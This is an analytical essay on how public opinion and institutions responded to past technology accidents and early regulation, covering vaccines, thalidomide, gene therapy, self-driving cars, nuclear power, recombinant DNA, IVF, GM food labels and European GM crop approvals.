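Cutter Laboratories in California was one of the companies making Salk's polio vaccine, which contained virus killed with formaldehyde. Some of Cutter's batches still contained live virus. They paralysed about 200 people, including relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children, and killed 10. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April 1955, and in early May the surgeon general halted the national vaccination programme while inspectors checked every manufacturer.

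Vaccination restarted that month under stricter testing. Some parents held back, but polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, which probably reassured them.

Thalidomide did far more harm. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it in 1957 as an exceptionally safe sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died soon after birth. Grünenthal had played down early reports of nerve damage in patients and withdrew the drug only in November 1961, after a Hamburg paediatrician linked it to the malformations.

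Few Americans took thalidomide, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve it without better safety data. When newspapers told her story in July 1962, a drug bill by Senator Estes Kefauver had stalled in Congress. Kefauver had spent years investigating high prices and useless medicines. Thalidomide became what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported harm that pushes an issue up the agenda, and the bill became law in October.

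The best-known requirement of Kefauver's law was that companies must prove a drug works before selling it. That wouldn't have kept thalidomide off the market, since it was an effective sedative. The accident won votes for the law, which Kefauver had designed largely for other reasons. New drugs reached the American market much more slowly afterwards, but people kept taking medicines. Thalidomide returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.

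Gene therapy came closer to ending after a patient died in a trial. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a rare liver disorder with diet and drugs, took part in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999 that could not have cured him. Researchers injected him with a modified virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later from a massive immune reaction. Investigators found that the team had not promptly reported side effects in earlier patients and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after similar treatment. The lead researcher also had a stake in a company that could profit from the work.

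The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and investors and scientists left the field. Several children in French and British trials later developed leukaemia from a treatment that had otherwise repaired their immune systems. The United States did not approve its first gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017. This long delay doesn't fit the definition of a backlash very well, because there was hardly any public campaign against gene therapy and patients' families mostly wanted the research to continue.

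Self-driving cars have had two comparable shocks. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and in 2020 the company transferred its self-driving business to a rival.

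On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Waymo, which operated in the same city throughout, kept its permits and provided a record number of rides in California in 2026.

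| Accident | Direct harm | Response | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No known deaths | New safety rules; support for new plants fell, then partly recovered | Orders had already stopped; the fleet grew until 1990 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths; perhaps thousands later | Stronger opposition in many countries | Slower building in democracies; France kept its plants |
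| Fukushima, 2011 | Few or no radiation deaths; over 2,000 linked to evacuation | Germany chose to leave nuclear power | Divided; American support at or near record levels by 2025 |
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | 10 deaths, about 200 people paralysed | National halt of a few weeks, stricter testing | Polio vaccination became routine |
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | More than 10,000 babies harmed | Withdrawal; US drug law of 1962 | Medicines unaffected overall; the drug returned in 1998 |
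| Jesse Gelsinger, 1999 | 1 death | Trials halted, investment fell | First US approval for an inherited disease in 2017 |
| Uber, 2018 | 1 death | Tests suspended | Uber left the field; others continued |
| Cruise, 2023 | 1 serious injury | Permits suspended | Cruise closed its service; Waymo expanded |

### What separates the two groups

Hope of escaping a terrible disease seems to have protected the polio vaccine and gene therapy after their accidents better than any benefit people had already felt. The vaccine was two weeks old when the first reports of paralysis came in, and nobody had a gene therapy to be grateful for in 1999. Past benefits could explain why people forgave medicines, which nearly everyone had used by 1961, but they did not protect American nuclear plants, which had been supplying electricity for two decades before their accident.

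Two cases also support the idea that a technology is more likely to survive an accident when it has no good substitute. American parents in 1955 could not get another polio vaccine, and the French government in the 1970s had no domestic source of energy comparable to nuclear power, whereas American utilities could burn coal. Self-driving taxis are an exception, because they survived two serious accidents even though every passenger could take an ordinary taxi.

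Having a single culprit helps a technology survive an accident if other companies make the same product and people can tell them apart. Parents could blame Cutter, and Californians could blame Cruise while continuing to ride with Waymo. Uber and Grünenthal also fit this explanation, which has more supporting cases than any other. But the companies may differ less than people think. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who wrote a history of the Cutter accident, found that another manufacturer's vaccine had also paralysed children but attracted far less attention.

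Blaming an accident on one company or country doesn't always protect the rest of the industry. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies could plausibly blame the Soviet reactor design, which lacked the kind of containment building that had worked at Three Mile Island. Many Europeans turned against their own reactors anyway. They may have thought of nuclear power as one thing, just as cheese buyers lost interest in French Vacherin after the Swiss recall.

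Candour seems to matter more to a company than to its technology. Cruise lost its permits largely because regulators said it had concealed information, even though a human driver had caused the first collision. But gene therapy survived researchers' failure to tell patients enough, and medicines survived Grünenthal's lack of candour about thalidomide. At Three Mile Island, officials didn't know what was happening inside the reactor, and their confident but wrong statements did as much damage as anything they held back.

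Distrust that predated the accident is a more promising explanation for nuclear power's trouble. Most Americans already opposed a local plant by 1978, and the accident seemed to confirm what critics had been saying. Arpad Pusztai's claims about GM potatoes similarly seemed to confirm existing distrust in Britain, where the government had admitted two years earlier that infected beef had probably killed people. Both cases suggest that an accident does more damage when it confirms an existing suspicion, and Mohorčich draws the same conclusion from the nuclear record. Self-driving cars again don't fit, since most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in one.

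Some technologies are also easier to restart after an accident, for practical reasons that have little to do with public opinion. A health department could restart vaccination as soon as safe batches arrived, and Waymo can add cars a few at a time. A utility that wants to return to nuclear power has to commit billions of dollars for about a decade and hope that demand, interest rates and safety rules don't change before the plant opens.

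## Early rules: whether regulating first reassures the public

Strict rules often follow an accident, as the American drug law of 1962 followed thalidomide. Gene splicing is a rare case in which scientists asked for restrictions before anyone had been hurt. Some people think such early rules reassure the public by showing that someone is in charge, while others think they frighten people, who assume that nobody would bother to restrict something harmless. Legislators considering AI laws hear both arguments.

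If rules reassure people, opposition should fall once the rules take effect, and countries that regulate early should see less of it. If rules make people think a technology is dangerous, opposition should rise instead.

### Recombinant DNA

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm over gene splicing to 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that such work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks.

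In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to replace the pause with a system of containment, in which riskier experiments required more secure laboratories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this system into guidelines with four levels of laboratory, the strictest of which needed airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants, but they weren't breaking the law.

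The dispute grew after these early rules, which suggests they did not reassure people. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, describes "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after Asilomar.

The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been comparing the research to Frankenstein and told the hearing he wasn't joking. The following month, the council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three more months.

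Members of Congress were worried too, and between 1976 and 1979 they introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. None became law, because some members wanted strong penalties while others preferred to leave the matter to scientists or local governments. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop the research until the NIH published a full study of its environmental impact.

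Some scientists thought their own caution had alarmed the public. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of gene splicing who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that people had "widely misinterpreted" this caution as a sign that danger was likely. Fogelman, a legal scholar, writes that scientists hardly ever ask for regulation, and that their request drew unprecedented public interest in the research.

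But the fear did not last. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* caused no harm, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Walters also argues that scientists gained public confidence by raising safety questions before there was any evidence of harm, and he contrasts this with the British government's assurances about beef. He offers no polling to support the comparison, and he sat on the NIH's advisory committee for three terms. Surveys from the late 1980s suggest that most Americans had no opinion that the rules could have changed. In one survey, reported by Agres in *US Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*, 39% had never heard of genetic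 engineering. The guidelines may have calmed politicians, activists and worried scientists, but they can't have done much to reassure people who didn't know the research existed.

Cambridge offers better evidence of how ordinary people responded, because the council asked a group of residents to study the research and recommend a policy. They recommended letting it continue under additional safeguards. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the council agreed unanimously in February 1977, with even Vellucci voting in favour. The city's ordinance was stricter than the federal guidelines. It required the committees overseeing the research to include representatives of laboratory technicians, who would be among the first exposed if something escaped.

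The NIH made a similar change in 1978, when the government told it to add lay members to its advisory committee. Fredrickson feared they wouldn't understand the science, but later decided they had helped reduce the political tension. Rules may reassure people more when outsiders help write them. This conclusion is tentative, though, because Cambridge is one city with an unusual number of scientists, and the safety record was improving at the same time.

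### Did scientists keep the agenda narrow?

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-regulation. Its critics think the scientists limited the discussion to laboratory safety in order to keep control of the research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

*CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, develops this criticism. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting also didn't address patents, the effects on farmers, or the deliberate release of altered organisms, which later happened when farmers planted GM crops. According to the paper, the bitter dispute over GM crops reopened every question that Asilomar had excluded. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, similarly argues that scientific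 self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence in the short run but produces distrust later.

The description of the agenda is accurate, and the scientists clearly had an interest in avoiding legislation. The claim about later distrust is harder to accept. If it were right, the backlash should have been worst in the United States, because American scientists dominated the meeting and American regulators went on to approve GM crops with little public debate, but it was worst in Europe. Patients also accepted GM medicine, which was developed in the same laboratories under the same guidelines.

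The NIH also had a conflict of interest, since it both funded and supervised the research. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role in nuclear power and lost the public's trust. Walters thinks the arrangement worked for gene splicing partly because the NIH's committee met in public and published its records, and it also helped that no one was hurt.

### In vitro fertilisation before and after the rules

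In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Religious leaders objected, and some doctors doubted that the method could produce healthy children.

Most Americans approved of IVF within two weeks of the first IVF birth, before any government had written special rules for it. In a telephone poll of 2,684 adults in early August 1978, 93% had heard of the birth, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it (Kiefer 2003, *Gallup Brain*). If they couldn't have a child otherwise, 53% said they would use it themselves and 36% said they wouldn't. The wording of the approval question probably raised support, because it mentioned that IVF allowed childless couples to have a baby, although it also gave "not natural" as a reason to oppose it. Still, that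 benefit was obvious to anyone who had seen a photograph of the Browns.

Australians were even more positive. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for using IVF to help infertile married couples was already 77% in 1981 and reached 86% by 2001.

Britain took much longer to make rules. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and research on human embryos. Its 1984 report recommended that a public authority license both, and that scientists not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a faint line that marks where the body will form, appears at about that point. Parliament made the limit law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

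Warnock later called the 14-day limit "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament", in an interview quoted by BioEdge. The limit appealed because it set a definite number and exceeding it would be a crime, so people who worried about where embryo research might lead could see exactly where it had to stop.

But Parliament didn't accept the proposal immediately. In February 1985, seven months after the report, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the debating time. Scientists and patients then campaigned for the research, and in 1990 members of Parliament voted 364 to 193 to allow it. According to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, Warnock thought the six years between the report and the Act had given the public time to get used to the idea. That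 doesn't quite fit her claim that the limit was the only reason for success. The limit had already been proposed by the 1985 vote, so time and campaigning must have contributed.

The rule was also easy for scientists to accept, because for more than 30 years nobody could keep an embryo alive for even 13 days. It now constrains their research. In June 2026, when the limit was still in force, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics described calls to reform it.

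The United States reached much the same acceptance of IVF with very little federal regulation. According to Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979), a government ethics board held hearings around the country and concluded in 1979 that IVF research was ethically acceptable, which could have led to federal funding. But The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* reports that federal funds for this kind of work were still unavailable forty years after the first IVF birth. Without grants, the government couldn't control IVF through funding, as it had with gene splicing. Clinics developed IVF privately and largely followed their own profession's guidelines.

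Gallup's May 2024 poll, *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, found that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong. Special rules therefore can't have been necessary for people to accept the treatment. A simpler explanation, which applies in both countries, is that IVF helped couples who had no other way to conceive.

Rules may have mattered more for embryo research, which was the main subject of Warnock's limit and doesn't help any particular patient. The same poll found Americans split, 49% to 43%, on whether destroying frozen embryos is morally acceptable. Three months earlier, Alabama's Supreme Court had ruled that embryos count as children under state law, and several clinics there stopped treatment until the legislature protected them from lawsuits. Britain settled the legal status of embryo research in 1990, but a committee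 like Warnock's might not have produced the same settlement in the United States, where religion has more influence on politics.

### GM labels in Vermont

Labels are a mild form of regulation, but they raise the same question. Opponents of compulsory GM labels argued that shoppers would read them as warnings. Supporters thought labels would make the food seem less risky by giving people a sense of control.

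Vermont is the only American state where a state law on labelling genetically engineered food has taken effect, and this created a natural experiment. From 1 July 2016, food companies had to print a short statement such as "produced using genetic engineering" on packages sold there. A weaker national law overrode Vermont's later that month, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) combined surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, with three rounds before the labels appeared and two afterwards. It compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove the effect of anything that influenced the whole country, such as a national food scare.

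On a five-point scale, average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 afterwards, while in the rest of the country it rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.27. Opposition in Vermont therefore fell by about 0.28 points relative to elsewhere, and adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics hardly changed the result.

Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a more complicated model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends over time. The model estimates a fall of 0.59 points, and the 19% is that fall divided by Vermont's predicted score after labelling. It is more usual to divide by the score the model predicts Vermont would have had without labels, which gives 16%.

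The averages from each survey show how much depends on timing:

| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of the US: concern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap was almost exactly what it had been three years earlier. The estimated effect comes mostly from an unusually high opposition score in Vermont just before the labels appeared and an unusually low one a few months after. Opposition in Vermont had been rising until then, and the model with separate trends extends that rise past the labels' introduction, which is why its estimate is twice as large. Vermonters may have been stirred up as the law approached and calmed down once it took effect.

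The comparison group is also imperfect. Interviewers asked Vermonters by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply. People elsewhere answered an online question about how concerned they were that GM food would be a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. Kolodinsky and Lusk correctly reply that a constant difference between the questions cancels out when they compare changes, but the difference may not be constant, because opposition and short-term worry need not change together.

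It isn't clear how many Vermonters noticed the labels. The share who said they had looked for or seen information about genetic engineering was about the same before and after labeling began. Kolodinsky and Lusk don't claim to know why attitudes improved, but Lusk suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers who saw the label on a brand they trusted might conclude that the ingredients were fine. If so, their trust in the brand reassured them, and the same label on an unfamiliar product might reassure them less.

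The study is more convincing as evidence against the claim that labels frighten people. Opposition was lower in both surveys after July 2016 than just before, whereas a warning effect should have raised it. Labels could still reduce sales, since French bidders offered less for food once they learned it was GM. Labels don't reliably reassure people either. The European Union made GM labelling compulsory in the late 1990s, when opposition there was climbing.

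### Nanotechnology and the backlash that never came

In the early 2000s, many people expected nanotechnology to repeat the history of GM food. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought GM crops, called for a moratorium. In 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales, already a critic of GM food, was worried about "grey goo", a hypothetical mass of tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything.

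Governments tried to act on nanotechnology before a dispute began. A 2003 American law required the national nanotechnology programme to study its effects on society and the environment and seek the public's views. Britain asked its Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering for advice, and in 2004 they recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even when larger particles of the same substance were already in use. Most of this early activity was research and consultation. Binding rules came later. From 2013, for example, the European Union required cosmetics to list any nanomaterials among their ingredients.

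No lasting backlash followed, and these programmes may have prevented one. But most Americans polled in the 2000s had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and a safety programme can't directly reassure people who have never heard of the technology.

Two episodes support the simpler explanation that few people were paying attention. In 2006 about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. The incident didn't start a scare about nanotechnology, though the product's name alone might have been enough to cause one. In 2009 and 2010 the French government consulted the public more than most governments did, holding a series of debates around the country. Protesters disrupted several, and the organisers had to cancel some. The consultation gave a small group of opponents an audience they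 had lacked. More publicity for the safety work could also have divided people, as balanced information did in Kahan's experiment.

Safety research may still have helped indirectly, by preventing accidents that would have drawn public attention. In 2008, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes had effects in mice similar to those of asbestos, which gave manufacturers good reason to keep workers from inhaling them. No one can know how many injuries such warnings prevented. Preventing injuries is a good reason to do safety research early, but it has little to do with reassuring the public.

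### Early rules that did not prevent a backlash

Europe regulated GM organisms well before GM food reached its shops, but it still had a backlash that the United States mostly avoided. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to rely on existing laws, which covered the products of genetic engineering rather than the technique. The European Community passed a special law in 1990 that required official approval before anyone released a GM organism into the environment. GM food didn't reach European shops until 1996.

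Nuclear power also had early rules. From 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale plant began operating, American law required private companies to get a licence for a reactor. West Germany passed its own nuclear law in 1959.

| Technology | Special rules before it reached the public? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GM medicine, US | Yes: laboratory guidelines from 1976 | Accepted |
| IVF, Britain | No: the Act came 12 years after the first birth | Accepted |
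| IVF, US | No | Accepted |
| GM crops, US | No: existing laws | Accepted |
| GM crops, Europe | Yes: 1990 | Lasting backlash |
| Nuclear power, West Germany | Yes: 1959 | Welcomed at first, then lasting backlash |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly no | Accepted |

Governments are more likely to regulate early when a technology is dangerous or people are already uneasy about it, so the table doesn't show that early rules cause backlash. People in Denmark and West Germany were arguing about genetic engineering in the 1980s, before the European law existed, and nuclear power needed special rules whatever anyone thought of it. But the table is evidence against the idea that regulating first will keep the public calm.

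Whether it reassured or frightened people, Europe's approval system also gave opponents several opportunities to stop each new crop, because every crop needed the agreement of governments and officials.

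## Organised opposition: who had the power to block nuclear plants and GM crops

Public dislike of a technology stops it from being built or sold only when someone with the power to refuse acts. A judge can suspend a licence, a county can reject an evacuation plan, a government can vote no, and a supermarket can stop stocking a product. Political scientists call the points where one actor can stop a project or a law veto points. Opponents of GM crops in Europe found several, while opponents of nuclear power in France found almost none, and France now gets most of its electricity from reactors.

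If veto points matter, countries with similar amounts of protest but different veto points should have built different amounts of nuclear power, whereas if the size of the movement matters most, the countries with the biggest protests should have built the least.

### Nuclear power in France, West Germany and the United States

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt made the best-known case that veto points matter in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares anti-nuclear movements with similar aims in France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. Kitschelt sorted the countries by how easily outsiders could influence government decisions and how well the government could carry them out. He expected opponents to lobby and sue where they had access to decision-making, and to protest in the streets where they lacked it. He also expected a government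 with weak control over courts, regions and companies to struggle to complete its nuclear plans, even if it had ignored the protesters at first.

The German sociologist Dieter Rucht roughly quantified the outcomes in a chapter of Bauer's (1995) *Resistance to New Technology*. He scored resistance in 16 countries by how large and disruptive the protests were, from 0 in Belgium and Canada to 8 in West Germany. He then compared each country's nuclear capacity in 1988 with what it had ordered or begun building by 1974.

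| | France | West Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' access to decisions (Kitschelt) | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Government's ability to carry them out (Kitschelt) | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Resistance score (Rucht) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Capacity in 1988 compared with 1974 orders | +150% | No change | −57% |

The scores are Rucht's own estimates, and 1974 is an awkward starting point for France, which ordered most of its reactors later. But the difference between France and the United States is too large for the choice of year to explain.

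French opponents had few ways to influence nuclear policy. A state-owned utility, Électricité de France, planned the reactors with a small group of officials, and parliament did not vote on the large expansion of 1974. Protesters behaved much as Kitschelt would predict. Of the French protests that Rucht counted between 1970 and 1992, 24% were violent and only 0.3% took place in official hearings, compared with 10% and 6.5% in West Germany. In 1977 a protester died in clashes with police at Creys-Malville, where the state was building an experimental reactor.

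The French movement also lacked a powerful ally. The Communist Party and the largest trade union federation both supported nuclear power. The Socialists had been more critical, but after winning the 1981 election they cancelled one hotly disputed plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, and carried on with most of the programme. They allowed local referendums on new plants, but Kitschelt points out that regional bodies could overrule the results.

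In West Germany, regional governments licensed nuclear plants, and administrative courts could suspend the licences. Farmers and winegrowers at Wyhl occupied the site of a planned reactor in February 1975 and stayed for months. A court in Freiburg revoked the plant's licence in 1977. A higher court restored it in 1982, but by then the region had less need for the electricity, and the utility never built the plant.

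Kitschelt thought other writers had overestimated the power of the courts. When he wrote, no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. That was true of Wyhl too, but the lawsuit there delayed the plant for five years, which was enough to stop it. His claim soon went out of date as well. In 1988 West Germany's highest administrative court struck down the permit for Mülheim-Kärlich, a finished reactor on the Rhine, because of how officials had handled earthquake risk. The reactor had run for little more than a year and never reopened.

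The German party system eventually mattered more than the courts. Any party with 5% of the national vote gets seats in parliament, and the Greens, who had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, reached that threshold in 1983. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and passed the first phase-out law in 2002, nearly three decades after the occupation at Wyhl. A party of that size gets no seats under American voting rules, and very few under French ones unless a larger party helps it.

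American opponents had the most places to object. They could challenge a reactor at one hearing before construction and another before it opened, and they could go to court, state regulators or local government. Their most striking success was against the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, which cost its utility more than $5 billion and was finished but never sold any electricity. Federal rules required an evacuation plan after the Three Mile Island accident, but Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in any plan.

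Such vetoes did not always work. The governor of Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, but federal officials changed the rules to accept the utility's own plan, and one of Seabrook's two planned reactors opened in 1990. According to Sociology Lens' *Movements against nuclear power*, the sociologist Christian Joppke argued that America's fragmented political system lets new issues arise easily but often dilutes their strength. Opponents were not responsible for most of the American shortfall, because falling demand and rising costs had stopped new orders before the Three Mile Island accident.

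### Did more protest mean fewer reactors?

Across Rucht's 16 countries, the correlation between the resistance score and the growth of nuclear capacity is only about −0.2. It is roughly zero without Belgium, which had hardly any protest and ended up with more than four times the capacity it had ordered by 1974. Japan had as much resistance as the United States and exceeded its 1974 orders by 89%. Italy and Norway had resistance scores of 1 and no nuclear capacity in 1988.

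Rucht warns that 1988 may have been too early to judge. A movement that fails to stop a half-built reactor may still prevent the next one from being ordered, and by then West Germany had given up plans to expand. He expected most countries, though not France or Japan, to fit the theory by about 2010. He adds that opponents had an effect not shown in capacity figures by winning tighter safety standards, which made reactors more expensive. Regulators sometimes copied those standards in countries with little or no anti-nuclear movement.

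Referendums gave some movements the power to block nuclear plants, though the results could be very close. In 1978, just over half of Austrian voters refused to let the country's only reactor open, although it was already built. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes a Swiss proposal to give local authorities the power to approve or reject plants. Opponents of nuclear power hoped it would create many new ways to block plants, but voters rejected it by a margin of about 1%. Sweden's 1980 referendum had a less clear result. The winning option allowed more reactors to open but also promised an eventual phase-out, so each side could claim some success.

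A rival explanation is that governments protect nuclear power when they have no strong energy industry of their own. This fits France, which was short of oil and coal, and would also explain why the United States, with its stronger energy industry, could give opponents a hearing. Kitschelt replies that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries but retreated from nuclear power. The reply works better for Sweden than for West Germany, which had a lot of coal.

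Both explanations are probably partly right. Rucht summarises a study of eight Western European countries in which he and Atle Midttun found that fuel reserves and industrial structure explained much of the difference between nuclear programmes in 1974 and 1975, but hardly any by the late 1980s. Political institutions mattered more once there was an organised movement to use them, though they could not account for Sweden. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which covers 18 rich democracies before Chernobyl, Kolb concludes that public opinion and divisions among political leaders mattered as well as institutions. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht calls theories like Kitschelt's too simplistic to explain the variety of movements and tactics. A veto point is therefore better thought of as an opportunity that matters little unless someone inside the system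 is willing to use it.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

British shoppers had eaten food made using genetic modification for several years before the backlash began. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for the British parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) mention the tomato paste and "vegetarian" cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast. Some campaigners objected to both products, but shoppers mostly didn't, and press coverage of biotechnology was fairly favourable.

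The British government made its admission about infected beef in March 1996. That autumn, the first American GM soybeans arrived in European ports, and Greenpeace protested as the ships arrived. Only about 2% of the American crop was modified, but exporters had mixed the modified beans with the rest, so food companies could not easily avoid them and shoppers could not tell which products contained them. In December the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis, even though most member governments opposed it. Under the rules at the time, the governments could reject a crop outright only if they all agreed.

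Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. The announcement did not concern GM crops, but it kept genetic tampering in the news. The same month, Austria used a safeguard clause in the European law to ban the Novartis maize, and Luxembourg followed in March. In April more than 1.2 million Austrians, in a country of about 8 million, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

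Eurobarometer's method overstates firm opposition, but the dates of its surveys help to explain why opposition in France rose from 46% in 1996 to 65% in 1999. The first survey took place in autumn 1996, more than six months after the mad cow announcement, so the 46% already reflected its immediate effect. The announcement may still have made people readier to distrust what they heard next. In Austria, by contrast, opposition was already about 70% in 1996 and barely changed.

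Supermarkets acted before the worst of the publicity. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. The heaviest press coverage began eleven months later, on 12 February 1999, when the *Guardian* published a letter from 22 scientists about Arpad Pusztai's experiments on rats fed GM potatoes. According to Durant and Lindsey, GM food then led the national news for eight to ten days. Coverage quickly spread from the experiments to labelling, wildlife, organic farming, multinational companies and whether ministers were impartial.

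By that summer, most of the big British chains had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands, and the British branches of Unilever and Nestlé had made similar promises. Several continental chains joined in. These promises were easy to make, since soya is a minor ingredient in most processed food and shoppers saw no benefit in the GM version. They were also very hard to reverse. By 2002, British opposition on the Eurobarometer measure had fallen back below 40%, but the supermarkets did not bring GM ingredients back because no chain had much to gain by going first.

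In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new GM approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Together they had 30 of the 15 member states' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. France and Italy had environment ministers from Green parties, so campaigners had allies inside both governments.

The Commission could still have approved crops without the governments' agreement, as it had with the Novartis maize. It chose not to, and the EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. The five governments were therefore able to block new crops partly because the Commission was reluctant to repeat an unpopular decision.

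### How national bans became European rules

EU rules on GM crops became stricter, although a free market between countries might be expected to weaken strict rules, because companies can produce where the law is most lenient and sell everywhere else. Austria and Luxembourg had shown that a government could ban a crop the EU had approved, which left companies facing different rules in different national markets. Lenient governments could not lift their neighbours' bans, so the only way to restore a single market was to adopt common rules strict enough for the most sceptical governments to accept.

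The EU did this in two steps. A 2001 law required more thorough risk assessments, as well as monitoring after a crop went on sale, and limited each approval to ten years. Two further laws, which took effect in April 2004, required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and to label any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. The following month the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for sale as food, which ended the halt.

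The Commission had hoped the stricter rules would satisfy the sceptical governments, but they did not. Austria kept its bans, and many governments went on voting against new crops regardless of what the EU's scientific advisers said. In 2015 the EU gave up on a common policy for farmers and let each country ban the growing of GM crops that the EU had approved, which most countries did. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 120,000 hectares, nearly all of it in Spain, while American farmers grew them on about 75 million.

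### Why the United States was different

American opponents had fewer ways to block a GM crop. Under the policy of relying on existing laws, the FDA said in 1992 that it would treat most GM food like any other food, and companies consulted the agency voluntarily. No vote among governments could hold up approval, and no state could close its market as Austria had. GM ingredients were not labelled, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid them and supermarkets had little reason to compete over removing them.

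American opponents of GM crops also had weaker allies than those in Europe. Small farmers joined the campaign in France, but the main American farm organisations wanted the new seeds. No Green party held ministries in the US government. That government had not recently reversed itself on the safety of beef, and the country found its first case of mad cow disease only in December 2003.

Public opinion was also more favourable in the United States, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions. The StarLink case gives a better idea of how much they mattered. In 2000, campaigners found that taco shells contained traces of StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Companies recalled hundreds of products, and the maker withdrew the crop from sale. This could have become a scandal like those in Europe, since regulation had failed and people had already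 eaten the maize. Yet only StarLink was discredited, and farmers planted more GM maize in the following years.

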